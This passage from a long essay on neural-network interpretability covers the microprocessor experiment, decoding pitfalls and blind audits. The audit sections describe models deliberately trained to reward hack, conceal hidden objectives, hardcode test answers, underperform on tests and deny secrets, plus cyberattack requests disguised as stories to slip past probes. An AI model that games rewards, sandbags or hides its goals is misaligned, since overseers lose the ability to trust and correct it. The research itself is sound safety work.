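Some explanations are compatible because they describe a network at different levels of detail. The small network that adds on a clock can be described in terms of rotations or individual multiplications, and both descriptions can be true. Williams and colleagues make the same point with their comparison to ecosystems, organs and molecules. But this does not explain away the XOR counts, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and level of detail. Two of those explanations can conflict, so that at most one is right about a given neuron.

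*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that these results are compatible with realism, the view that each network contains a single true algorithm. There could be one true algorithm even if today's tests are too weak to single it out. The results only mean that realists have to show that their evidence excludes the alternatives.

### Which claims survive

Claims that rest only on a probe's accuracy are the most vulnerable to false positives. A sentiment probe that beats guessing might do equally well on an untrained network, so we should not treat its accuracy as evidence of learning until someone has checked. The linear probes for "mine" and "yours" on Othello-GPT are stronger evidence because their accuracy was far above both the untrained network's and Garg's floor.

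The interventions on Othello-GPT also hold up well. Nanda and colleagues took their directions from probes trained to read the board, and did not search for directions that change the next move. Such a probe is unlikely to include a dormant activation, because an activation that never varies does not help predict anything. Adding one direction for a square is also far more constrained than the unrestricted mappings in Sutter and colleagues' proof.

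The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku vary more in how vulnerable they are to this problem. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" features with "California" features, they used features from a transcoder trained to reproduce the model's computation, so nobody had searched for a direction that would produce "Sacramento". Their replacement of "antonym" features with "synonym" features is more vulnerable because it required an unusually strong intervention, which might have activated a path the model does not normally use.

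Claims about a whole mechanism need more caution. A researcher who finds a circuit that reproduces some behaviour can call it *a* working circuit, but must rule out others before calling it *the* circuit. Zhong and colleagues' test for telling Clock networks from Pizza networks is a good example of how to do this, although even this test cannot show that a network has no other way of computing its answers.

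None of these failures supports the view that claims about a network's internal representations are meaningless. The authority feature in a random network counts as a false positive only because its activations contradict its description. Anyone who cites such errors against interpretability therefore assumes that its claims can be true or false.

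## What does the comparison with brains show?

Interpretability researchers have borrowed many of their tools from neuroscience, along with warnings such as the brain scan that appeared to show activity in a dead salmon. Both pessimists and optimists about understanding networks compare them with brains. Pessimists argue that we still do not understand brains after a century of study and will not understand networks either. Optimists reply that neuroscientists make well-supported claims about particular cells without understanding the whole brain. Some philosophers add that we attribute beliefs to each other every day even though we cannot see into each other's heads.

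### The microprocessor experiment

Nobody can explain how a whole brain works, as the pessimists say, but this may be for lack of data, since neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain in detail. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether complete data would help by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I.

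The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory and carries it out. An instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores inside the chip. An adder made of logic gates does the sum, and each gate consists of a few transistors, which act as electrical switches. Engineers understand the chip at all of these levels, so Jonas and Kording could check their findings against how it actually works.

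Other researchers had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording used this map to simulate the chip, started three games on it, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated them as three behaviours of an animal. The simulation was too slow for anyone to play the games.

Neuroscientists have learned a lot by studying what people and animals can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Jonas and Kording imitated such damage by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first frame.

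| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail to start | 200 |
| One game fails to start | 186 |
| All three games start | 1,565 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

If disabling a transistor stops only *Donkey Kong*, someone who did not know how the chip works might describe that transistor as specialised for the game. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations that any game could use. Suppose a transistor helps carry a 1 in additions, and only *Donkey Kong* needs such an addition before its first frame. Disabling the transistor would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, but another game might need it a few seconds later.

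Other popular methods also produced results that looked like findings about real brains.

| Method | Result | Why it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type of transistor |
| Compare how often a transistor switches on with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly "tuned" to brightness | The examples they examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
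| Average the activity in each area | Rhythms that differ between areas | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Predict one area's activity from another's past activity | Some real influences between areas | In one game, the method missed a real influence of the accumulator (the register that collects results) on the other registers |
| Summarise all activity with six patterns | Patterns that match the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

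The study supports the pessimists in one respect. Complete data and popular methods were not enough to understand the chip, and complete data is the main advantage network researchers have over neuroscientists.

But engineering students learn how such chips work every year. A method can therefore fail to reveal a mechanism that exists and that people can understand. Progress on brains may likewise be slow because access and methods are poor, rather than because brains are too complex to understand.

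The study also does not suggest that claims about the inside of the chip are meaningless. The claim that disabling a transistor stops *Donkey Kong* can be true even if the claim that the transistor is specialised for *Donkey Kong* is false, so it is a mistake to infer what a part is for from what fails without it.

Jonas and Kording thought their experiments would have been more informative if they had been able to control which instructions the chip was carrying out, or had known to look for adders. Neural network researchers can often design such experiments. Patching is like changing the number in a register from 3 to 4 just before the chip adds 5 to it. If the sum changes from 8 to 9, the register supplies one of the numbers for the addition. We learn much more from this than from seeing that a game fails to start. Lindsey and colleagues did this kind of experiment when they replaced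 "Texas" features with "California" features.

However, nobody has a blueprint of a language model to check such findings against. Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, distinguish two sources of this opacity. Training produces a working network without revealing how it works, and the explanation may still be complicated once someone finds it. The chip's designers, by contrast, had to know how it would work to build it. Methods for studying networks and brains therefore need testing on systems that people already understand. Jonas and Kording recommend processors for this, and *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes artificial networks.

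### Simple recipes, complicated results

Kording later developed a more general argument with Timothy Lillicrap in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019). They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. The code specifies the architecture (how the neurons are arranged), the objective (the error that training should reduce) and the learning rule (how the weights change). The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain in a similarly short text how it tells a cat from a dog.

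They illustrate the difference with two board games. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a similarly short list of rules for Go. A few rules help, but those left out still matter a lot, and writers of instruction books have largely failed to capture them.

Lillicrap and Kording expect everyday knowledge to be more like Go. Balloons, for instance, are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns, and we cannot deduce these facts from a general principle. Engineers have tried to compress networks that sort pictures, but on one standard task they could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters, and a person could not read even the compressed networks.

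The rules by which a brain develops and learns may also be fairly compact, even if the knowledge it acquires is not. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and much of it is redundant or has nothing to do with the brain. Lillicrap and Kording advise neuroscientists to study how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. They also doubt that brains can be summarized the way temperature and pressure summarize a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

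This is a better argument for pessimism than the slow progress of neuroscience, because it gives a reason why a short description might not exist. But Lillicrap and Kording mean a description that could do the network's job, as three rules can for tic-tac-toe. They allow that rougher models can be useful, for example to predict eye movements. The claim that the review model has a sentiment direction is not meant to replace the model, so it can be true even if no short replacement exists.

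Knowing how a network was built and trained is also not enough to know what it has learned. The code for the review model is the same before and after training, so we cannot use it to determine whether the trained model has a sentiment direction. Zhong and colleagues had to examine each network to find out whether it had learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm.

Training can also make a network simpler. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), measures of internal complexity typically fall when a network moves from memorising to generalising, as Nanda and colleagues' small network did. This suggests that something more compact replaces the memorised examples. Lillicrap and Kording themselves leave open whether people will one day understand networks that classify images, but they have no doubt that this would be far easier than understanding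 a human brain.

### Place cells and decoded brain activity

Neuroscience also has successes that do not depend on understanding the whole brain. In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported cells in a rat's hippocampus that were active when the animal was in a particular place. Researchers can use these place cells to estimate where a rat is. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues activated a small number of place cells in mice that were looking for a reward in a virtual environment. This biased the mice's behaviour, which is evidence that they use the cells to navigate.

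Neuroscientists made these claims without a complete map of the hippocampus, by predicting when the cells would be active, intervening on them and observing the effect. If such evidence supports a claim about a mouse, similar evidence should support a claim about a network. The optimists' argument is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks we must understand a whole system before we can say anything about a part of it.

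But neuroscientists have also made claims that their evidence did not support. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) criticises what it calls the decoder's dictum, the principle that if we can decode information from patterns of brain activity, we have strong evidence that the patterns represent it. A decoder is essentially a probe for brains. Researchers show people different pictures, record their brain activity and train a simple classifier to tell from new recordings which kind of picture they saw.

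The dictum's weakness is clearest in brain areas that researchers already understand fairly well. Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, while fewer than half of the cells in the primary visual cortex, V1, are sensitive to motion. In one brain-scanning study, however, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 data and only 65% from V5/MT+ data. A later study found that V1 responds more strongly overall to some directions than to others, a bias that V5/MT+ lacks. A classifier can use this bias to identify the direction even if the brain does not use it.

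Decoding can also fail when the information is there, so a decoder's failure is poor evidence that information is missing. Recordings from single cells in macaques show that some brain areas strongly represent the identity of faces, but researchers could not decode identity from scans of the same areas. The first linear probes on Othello-GPT also missed information that was there.

Decoding can also fail to show the form in which a system represents something. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. A decoder trained on both forms can learn to output 110, the binary form of 6, whenever it receives a 6, although the system it is reading contains only decimal numbers. Successful decoding shows that the two forms are systematically related, but not which one the system uses.

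Behavioural evidence helps, but Ritchie and colleagues do not consider a simple correlation with behaviour sufficient. In one experiment, researchers scanned people's brains while they told shapes apart. The researchers could decode a shape's category from two parts of the visual system, but decoding from only one of them worked on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones. This suggests that only the information in that part drives behaviour. Even so, a brain area might contain information that merely accompanies the information the brain uses.

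Ritchie and colleagues recommend testing whether the structure of brain activity predicts behaviour in a way that fits a psychological model. In some studies, a classifier drew a boundary between the activity patterns for two categories of object. The further a pattern was from the boundary, the faster people tended to categorise the object, as a standard theory of decisions predicts. A classifier can separate the categories without showing this relationship.

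These warnings also apply to probes on networks, but network researchers can test more directly whether a system uses information. They can change the activations that a probe reads and leave the others alone, as Nanda and colleagues did for single discs on the Othello board. Neuroscientists can rarely intervene so precisely in people. The failure of the decoder's dictum is therefore a reason to distrust probes used on their own, but researchers can still support claims about what networks use by testing them with such interventions.

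### Attributing beliefs to people and machines

We attribute beliefs to other people without recording their brains. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A loan officer can give reasons for turning someone down without knowing how much the applicant's untidy clothes influenced the decision. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent plausible reasons afterwards.

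Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of algorithmic decisions to resemble the ones we accept from people, which cite beliefs, desires and reasons. They base this on Dennett's intentional stance and do not think such explanations have to describe the algorithm's internal workings. Research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggests that we wrongly believe we understand how other people make decisions (Young 2022), which may explain why we expect more from machines.

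Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if this is so, it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI. Hill rejects the second premise, and it does look doubtful. One doctor's poor records do not excuse another's, especially if the other could easily keep better ones.

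Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue for holding machines to a higher standard. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. An automatic system relied heavily on a single sensor for the angle of the aircraft, and when the sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. Engineers most need to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to cause a disaster, and explaining the crash by saying that the system believed the aircraft was climbing would leave this out.

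Günther and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that explanations of this kind can matter for people too, for instance when a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily. But they argue that we can usually specify the design of an algorithm more clearly than the wiring of a brain. We are also more responsible for what an algorithm does, because people designed it and can change it.

The aircraft example is only partly relevant to neural networks. Engineers chose the rules of the stabilising system, but nobody chose the rules that a trained network follows, and its architecture alone does not reveal them. The argument is more persuasive when applied to experiments, because researchers can trace and change a network's activations far more easily than brain activity. We can therefore reasonably expect more evidence about a network than about a loan officer. In a later paper, Zerilli also considers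 when we need explanations that go deeper than the intentional stance.

The comparison with people shows that opacity does not rule out every claim about what a system represents. Suppose a friend walks up to a shop, sees a dark window and turns back. We can reasonably say that she believes the shop is closed, although we have no idea what her neurons are doing. But our evidence is her behaviour, which does not show which neurons carry the belief. Likewise, the intentional stance might justify saying that a language model believes something, but not that a particular direction in its activations represents it.

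We also know that our friend has a brain much like ours and learned about shops in much the same way, so her behaviour probably has similar causes to ours. This inference is much weaker for a language model, because it has learned to imitate what people write. A child who says she added two numbers by carrying the 1 probably did. Claude 3.5 Haiku also reported carrying the 1, but its report did not match what went on inside it. People's reports about themselves can be wrong too, but we have a better idea of when to trust them.

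### Biological methods for language models

Some researchers use the comparison with living things to decide which experiments to run. In their work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues compare language models to organisms because training and evolution are both fairly simple processes that have produced intricate mechanisms. They liken their tools to a microscope. Lillicrap and Kording have a similar view of how simple processes lead to complicated results, but Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the results are worth examining.

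Neuroscientists find the parts of a person's brain that specialise in language by comparing responses to sentences with responses to lists of made-up words. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same comparison to find the most language-selective units in 18 language models. Disabling those units severely damaged the models' performance on language tasks, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen units did not.

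The random units are an important control because any damage might have impaired the models. The experiment supports the claim that the selected units matter for language but, as with Jonas and Kording's transistors, it does not reveal what each unit computes.

Theories about brains can also supply predictions to test in neural networks. Global workspace theory, for example, predicts sudden ignition. Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-space for ignition after Dehaene and Naccache asked for evidence. The test could have failed, so the comparison was more than a metaphor.

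*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) looks to neuroscience for a general framework as well as individual methods. A framework would be useful because interpretability research has many intriguing results but little agreement on its basic concepts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it has not yet settled on a common approach.

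### Where the comparison breaks down

Studying a network differs from studying a brain in several ways, and not all of them favour the network.

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | A small sample of cells, or coarse averages over many | Every activation |
| Repetition | The brain changes between trials | The same input gives almost exactly the same activations |
| Intervention | Hard to restrict to chosen cells | Researchers can set any activation to any value |
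| Copies | No exact copies | Unlimited copies, as well as retrained and random versions |
| Past experience | Mostly unrecorded | Developers can keep a complete record of training |
| Common structure | Similar in most people, and partly shared with other animals | Can vary with the design and even the random starting weights |
| Source of functions | Evolution and learning | Design and training |

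The advantages of access to a network's internals have been clear for some time. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) used this access to ask what it would mean to understand a network, and how few measurements would be enough. The paper expressed doubt that the answers would directly explain how brains work, but hope that they would lead to better experiments on brains.

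Being able to copy a network may be the most useful of these advantages. Researchers can compare a trained network with the same network before training and with a hundred others whose connections are random, which allows them to tell what training has added. Neuroscientists who find place cells in an adult rat cannot compare its brain with the same brain before the rat had any experience, or with the brains of a hundred rats whose connections are random. Exact repetition also helps, because when an intervention changes a network's output, researchers can be sure the output would not have changed without it.

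However, the biology that brains share makes it easier to build on earlier findings about them. V5/MT+ is in roughly the same place in different people and responds to motion in all of them, so researchers who study a few brains usually learn something about the rest. A discovery about one network may not hold for the next version, so researchers have to check.

Evolution also gives us an independent reason to expect certain representations. Animals that keep track of where they are find food and avoid danger more easily, so it is not surprising that rats have cells that respond to particular places. Training can play a similar role for networks, at least on Shea's theory of content, but we have less experience in judging which representations it favours.

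Complete access to a network mostly helps us test claims that it contains and uses some information. The evidence for these claims can be better than anything neuroscientists have about a human brain. The lack of shared biology matters more when we infer beliefs from what a model writes, or assume that two models work the same way. If claims about place cells are meaningful, so are claims about networks that rest on the same kind of evidence. But we need experiments on the review model itself to find out whether it has a sentiment direction.

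## Do interpretations reveal things that can be checked?

Researchers who interpret a network usually choose the question, run the experiments and judge the answer themselves. In a blind test, someone else hides a fact about the model and compares it with the researchers' answer. For example, the developers of the review model could secretly train it to favour one studio's films, then give it to investigators who have to work out what is wrong with it.

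If claims about the inside of networks were empty, investigators who relied on them would do no better than guessing. Suppose the developers toss a coin for each of 20 copies of the model to decide whether it gets the bias. Someone guessing would have only about a one in 5,000 chance of classifying 18 or more copies correctly, so a score that high would be hard to dismiss as luck.

Beating chance does not show that looking inside the model helped, because the investigators might have done just as well by asking it about the studio's films. Internal methods therefore also need to outperform plain questioning. Even when they do, the investigators may have found a useful signal without correctly identifying what it represents.

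### An audit for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran a blind audit of a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in how training scores answers (reward hacking) and to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

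Three successes out of four are unlikely to be lucky guesses, given how many things could be wrong with a model. It is less clear how much the analysis of activations contributed. In a later online discussion, Marks wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good baseline in the audit. He took this to show that training data are easier to understand without interpretability tools than he and his colleagues had realised. A team that finds revealing documents in the training data does not need any account of the model's internals. But outsiders cannot search the training data when a company keeps them private.

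### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can take such a test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, which could start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

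The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training models on example conversations or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing to the behaviour. One trained them on good evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. With 14 behaviours, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. The table shows some of the results.

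| Tools the agent had | Runs in which it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering (adding a direction meant to make the model more honest) | 22.3% |
| Chat and prefilling (making the model begin its answer with chosen words), with many openings generated automatically | 51.6% |
| Chat and text completion (making the model continue a document), with many openings generated automatically | 58.0% |

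The best tools did not use activations. Internal tools helped mainly with models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made the agent slightly worse on models given the harder training. But the best questioning tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest group, the models trained on conversations and given the harder training. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points for that group.

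In one case, a tool that reads a model's internals clearly helped the agent. The model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had the features that a sparse autoencoder found in the model's activations, it succeeded in 8, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. Activation oracles, which describe activations in sentences, raised the number to 14, and two of the automated questioning tools each raised it to 15.

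The agent used the features only as hints. It then questioned the model, and success depended on its final guess about the model's behaviour. A somewhat inaccurate label could still have led it to the right topic, so these successes show that the activations supplied a useful signal but do not confirm that the labels were correct.

Failures are also hard to interpret, because the agent can miss a behaviour even when the tool provides a useful clue. One model wrote programs that merely contained the expected test answers. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering, by contrast, often misled the agent by making models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

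### Secrets that models use but deny

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to use information while denying that they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Another followed an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing the instruction. A third gave advice suited to a user of one gender but claimed not to know the user's gender.

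A smaller language model acted as the auditor and tried to guess the secret from a single exchange. In some trials it also received readings of the activations, either as features from a sparse autoencoder or as words from the logit lens. The logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens, applies the model's own output table directly to activations from a middle layer.

On ordinary prompts, these readings improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. Cywiński and colleagues then gave the auditor readings from the same models before they had learned their secrets. These did not help and sometimes misled it, except where the original model could already decode some of the encoded instructions. This is a good null control because it indicates that the auditor benefited from information about the secrets in the readings, not simply from extra text.

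Prefilling again beat the internal methods. When the researchers made a model begin its answer with words such as "My secret is:", the auditor succeeded more than 90% of the time for both the encoded instructions and the user's gender. The internal methods were weaker partly because a model can refuse to reveal a secret without using it. The activations during a refusal may therefore contain no trace of the word "gold" even if the model has learned it.

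The models' behaviour shows that they used the secrets somehow, but the auditor could have succeeded even if the readings came from a by-product of the state that shaped the advice. Only an intervention, such as changing the reading from "female" to "male", could show whether they did.

Questioning a model does not always work. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an auditing game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which auditors who saw only inputs and outputs could not identify the models that deliberately did badly on tests.

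### Planted and natural behaviours

A planted behaviour may be easier to find by examining a model's internals than one that arose by accident. Narrow extra training tends to change a small part of a model's representations, and Julian Minder and colleagues have shown that simple methods can read traces of the training data from those changes. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the secret-word models on little except the secret, and the internal methods worked unrealistically well. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data, the advantage shrank.

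Tests with planted behaviours may also make the questioning methods look more effective than they are. Current models are not very good at concealing information, and a more capable model might not reveal it when someone chooses the first words of its answer. The model would still have to represent the information in some form to act on it. This is the main reason to expect methods that examine a model's internals to become more valuable, though experiments have not yet shown that they do.

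The agents and auditors also knew there was something to find. Someone examining an ordinary model doesn't know whether there is, and has no known answer to check their findings against. Even in the planted models, the agent could find a real fault left over from the original training and have its guess marked wrong.

### Sparse autoencoders and ordinary probes

Another way to test an interpretability tool is to give it a practical job and see whether a simpler tool does it just as well. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing sparse autoencoders this way, on recognising prompts in which a user wants to do harm. They trained detectors on some ways of disguising a harmful request and tested them on others. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as one to put an alarming text into capital letters.

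A detector based on a few autoencoder features coped worse with new disguises than an ordinary linear probe. The researchers had hoped it would cope better by ignoring superficial patterns. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one. A detector using a single feature could not even fit the training examples well. One using about 20 features could, but it still did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than one trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

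This finding and similar ones elsewhere led the team to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they did not call the method useless. Its features had revealed, for example, that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking for question marks.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two approaches on 113 tasks, from recognising front-page headlines to spotting ungrammatical sentences. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its performance on another. They then added autoencoder probes to the options and repeated the process. Performance should have improved if the autoencoders offered something new, but on average it fell slightly. Autoencoder probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce, when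 one answer was much rarer than the other, when some of the labels were wrong, or when the test examples differed from the training examples.

Some early results had looked better for autoencoder probes. On 60 of the tasks, autoencoder probes that used the whole text beat ordinary probes that used only its last token 19.6% of the time. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the ordinary probes use the whole text too, the figure fell to 8.7%. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the team writes that promising results repeatedly disappeared in this way once they found a strong baseline.

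The study also tested what individual features respond to. One feature, labeled "mentions of living rooms", identified English sentences containing the phrase almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the score dropped to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The label was therefore too broad.

Another feature, which was active on ungrammatical sentences, exposed labeling errors that nobody had planted in a well-known dataset. Many of the sentences that activated the feature but were labeled grammatical turned out to be ungrammatical. The majority vote of three language models differed from about a quarter of the labels in a sample of the dataset. An ordinary probe exposed the same problem, so finding it did not require an autoencoder, but both methods relied on activations.

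### What the negative results count against

Marks disputed the DeepMind team's conclusion. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into concepts people understand might not yield better detectors, so the experiments did not test whether the split was right. A member of the team replied that we need to detect harmful intent, and that the large gap suggested the autoencoder had missed the right concept, unless the model has no such concept.

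Another participant in the discussion with Marks suggested that a model might have a category that resembles harmful intent but differs slightly from the one people use to label prompts. A feature that captured the model's category exactly would then score lower on the human labels than a probe trained on them. This seems right, so accuracy on those labels measures only how well a tool finds the category people chose, which may not be one the network uses.

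Marks also said that a probe used only to classify inputs should not count as interpretability. Such a probe can work without anyone knowing what its direction means or whether the model uses it. But a linear probe that detects harmful intent even when it is disguised in new ways is good evidence that the activations contain this information.

A fairer test of the stronger claim, that an autoencoder finds a network's own features, uses data whose features are known in advance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial data from known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real activations may have a different structure, but if a method misses most of the known features, we have little reason to trust the features it lists when we can't check them.

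### Probes in a deployed model

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that Google has deployed in Gemini. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every request, which is expensive. A probe costs less because it uses activations that the first model has to compute anyway.

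A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores, so it misses a short attack hidden in a very long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and 900,000 tokens of harmless code score −1 each. The average is almost −1. Kramár and colleagues instead averaged the scores over windows of ten tokens and used the highest average, which would be 10 in this example. The table compares the two probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers instructed to classify the same requests.

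| Detector | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories | False alarms on legitimate security questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 99.1% | 47.6% | 11.4% |
| Probe that uses windows | 3.0% | 42.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 20.7% | 14.1% |

The window probe had an error of 2.64% and Flash 2.04% on an overall measure that counts false alarms on everyday requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Running the probe first and sending Flash only the 8% of requests with the least certain probe results appeared to do better than using either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

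The legitimate security questions are the most informative here because they superficially resemble attacks. A probe that responded only to security jargon would have flagged most of them. The stories show that the information the probe relies on is often missing, or takes a different form, when an attack comes in an unfamiliar style. These results don't establish how Gemini represents cyberattacks, but the probe can be useful without doing so.

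### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In the studies described so far, someone could in principle have named the hidden fact in advance. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people do not yet have. AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without imitating human games, so its internal representations might include ideas that chess players have never had.

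The researchers searched those representations for concepts that were new and teachable. For each concept, they selected positions that illustrate it, together with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried to solve such positions on their own. They then studied examples with the solutions, and all four improved when they tried further positions.

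If each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of one in 20, and Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary. Practice could also explain part of the gain, since players who study any of AlphaZero's solutions may get better at predicting its moves. A larger study could test this by giving some players positions that illustrate a concept and others equally difficult positions chosen without regard to it.

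The grandmasters learned from example positions, not from a description of AlphaZero's computation, so they could have benefited even if the researchers had misunderstood a concept. But the positions must have shared something that a strong player could learn and apply to new ones. If later studies with a suitable comparison group confirm the gains, those gains will be evidence that the researchers captured a real pattern in how AlphaZero plays when they used its activations to select the positions. Nobody planted that pattern, and nobody could have found it by asking AlphaZero, because it does not produce text.

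## When is an interpretation good enough?

A chess coach can use the concepts that Schut and colleagues found in AlphaZero even if they leave out most of how AlphaZero chooses a move, but an engineer could not rely on them to guarantee that AlphaZero never makes a certain kind of blunder. This suggests that the standard for an interpretation depends on its use. Researchers have nevertheless tried to measure the quality of interpretations in general, most often for circuits.

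### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, completes sentences like "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to". Makelov and colleagues later found their patching illusion on the same task. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, the units in each attention layer that move information between tokens. Some of these heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

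The researchers measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeded its score for the wrong one. For the whole model, the average difference was 3.56. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is right but keeps the information that a name should come next. In the table, *F* is the average score difference, *M* is the model, *C* is the circuit and *K* is a set of parts that the researchers remove.

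| Criterion | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*) | They differ by 0.46, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's score |
| Completeness | *F* stays similar for circuit and model when both lose the same parts *K*, whatever *K* is | The worst *K* found gives a difference of 3.09 |
| Minimality | For every part of the circuit, there is a *K* such that removing the part as well changes *F* noticeably | Every part changes *F* by at least 1% of the model's score |

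A faithful circuit can be incomplete. Suppose a small network has two parts, *A* and *B*, that both copy the input. A circuit containing only *A* gets a perfect faithfulness score. But if we remove *A* from both the circuit and the network, the circuit is empty, while the network still works because *B* still copies the input.

Similarly, when Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the name in GPT-2 small, the score difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. They added these backups to their circuit, which then passed tests in which they removed random sets of parts or whole groups of heads. But a search that chose parts one by one to maximize the mismatch found the difference of 3.09. Their account was therefore still missing something, which its faithfulness score didn't show. A simpler circuit without the backups was about as faithful.

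Later studies often measure faithfulness from a baseline. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use the formula

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)),

where *m* is the strength of the preference for the right answer, *N* is the network and ∅ is the network with all its parts replaced. Suppose the review model prefers "positive" by 3.0 for an enthusiastic review. If we replace all its activations with those from a hostile review, the preference becomes −2.0. If we replace everything except the circuit, it is 2.0. The circuit's faithfulness is then (2.0 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.8.

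A circuit with a preference of 4.0 would score 1.2, which makes it no better a description of the network than a circuit that scores 0.8. Its preference for the right name is stronger than the network's, so it must leave out parts that weaken that preference. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that do this by lowering the right name's score.

### Scores that change with the test

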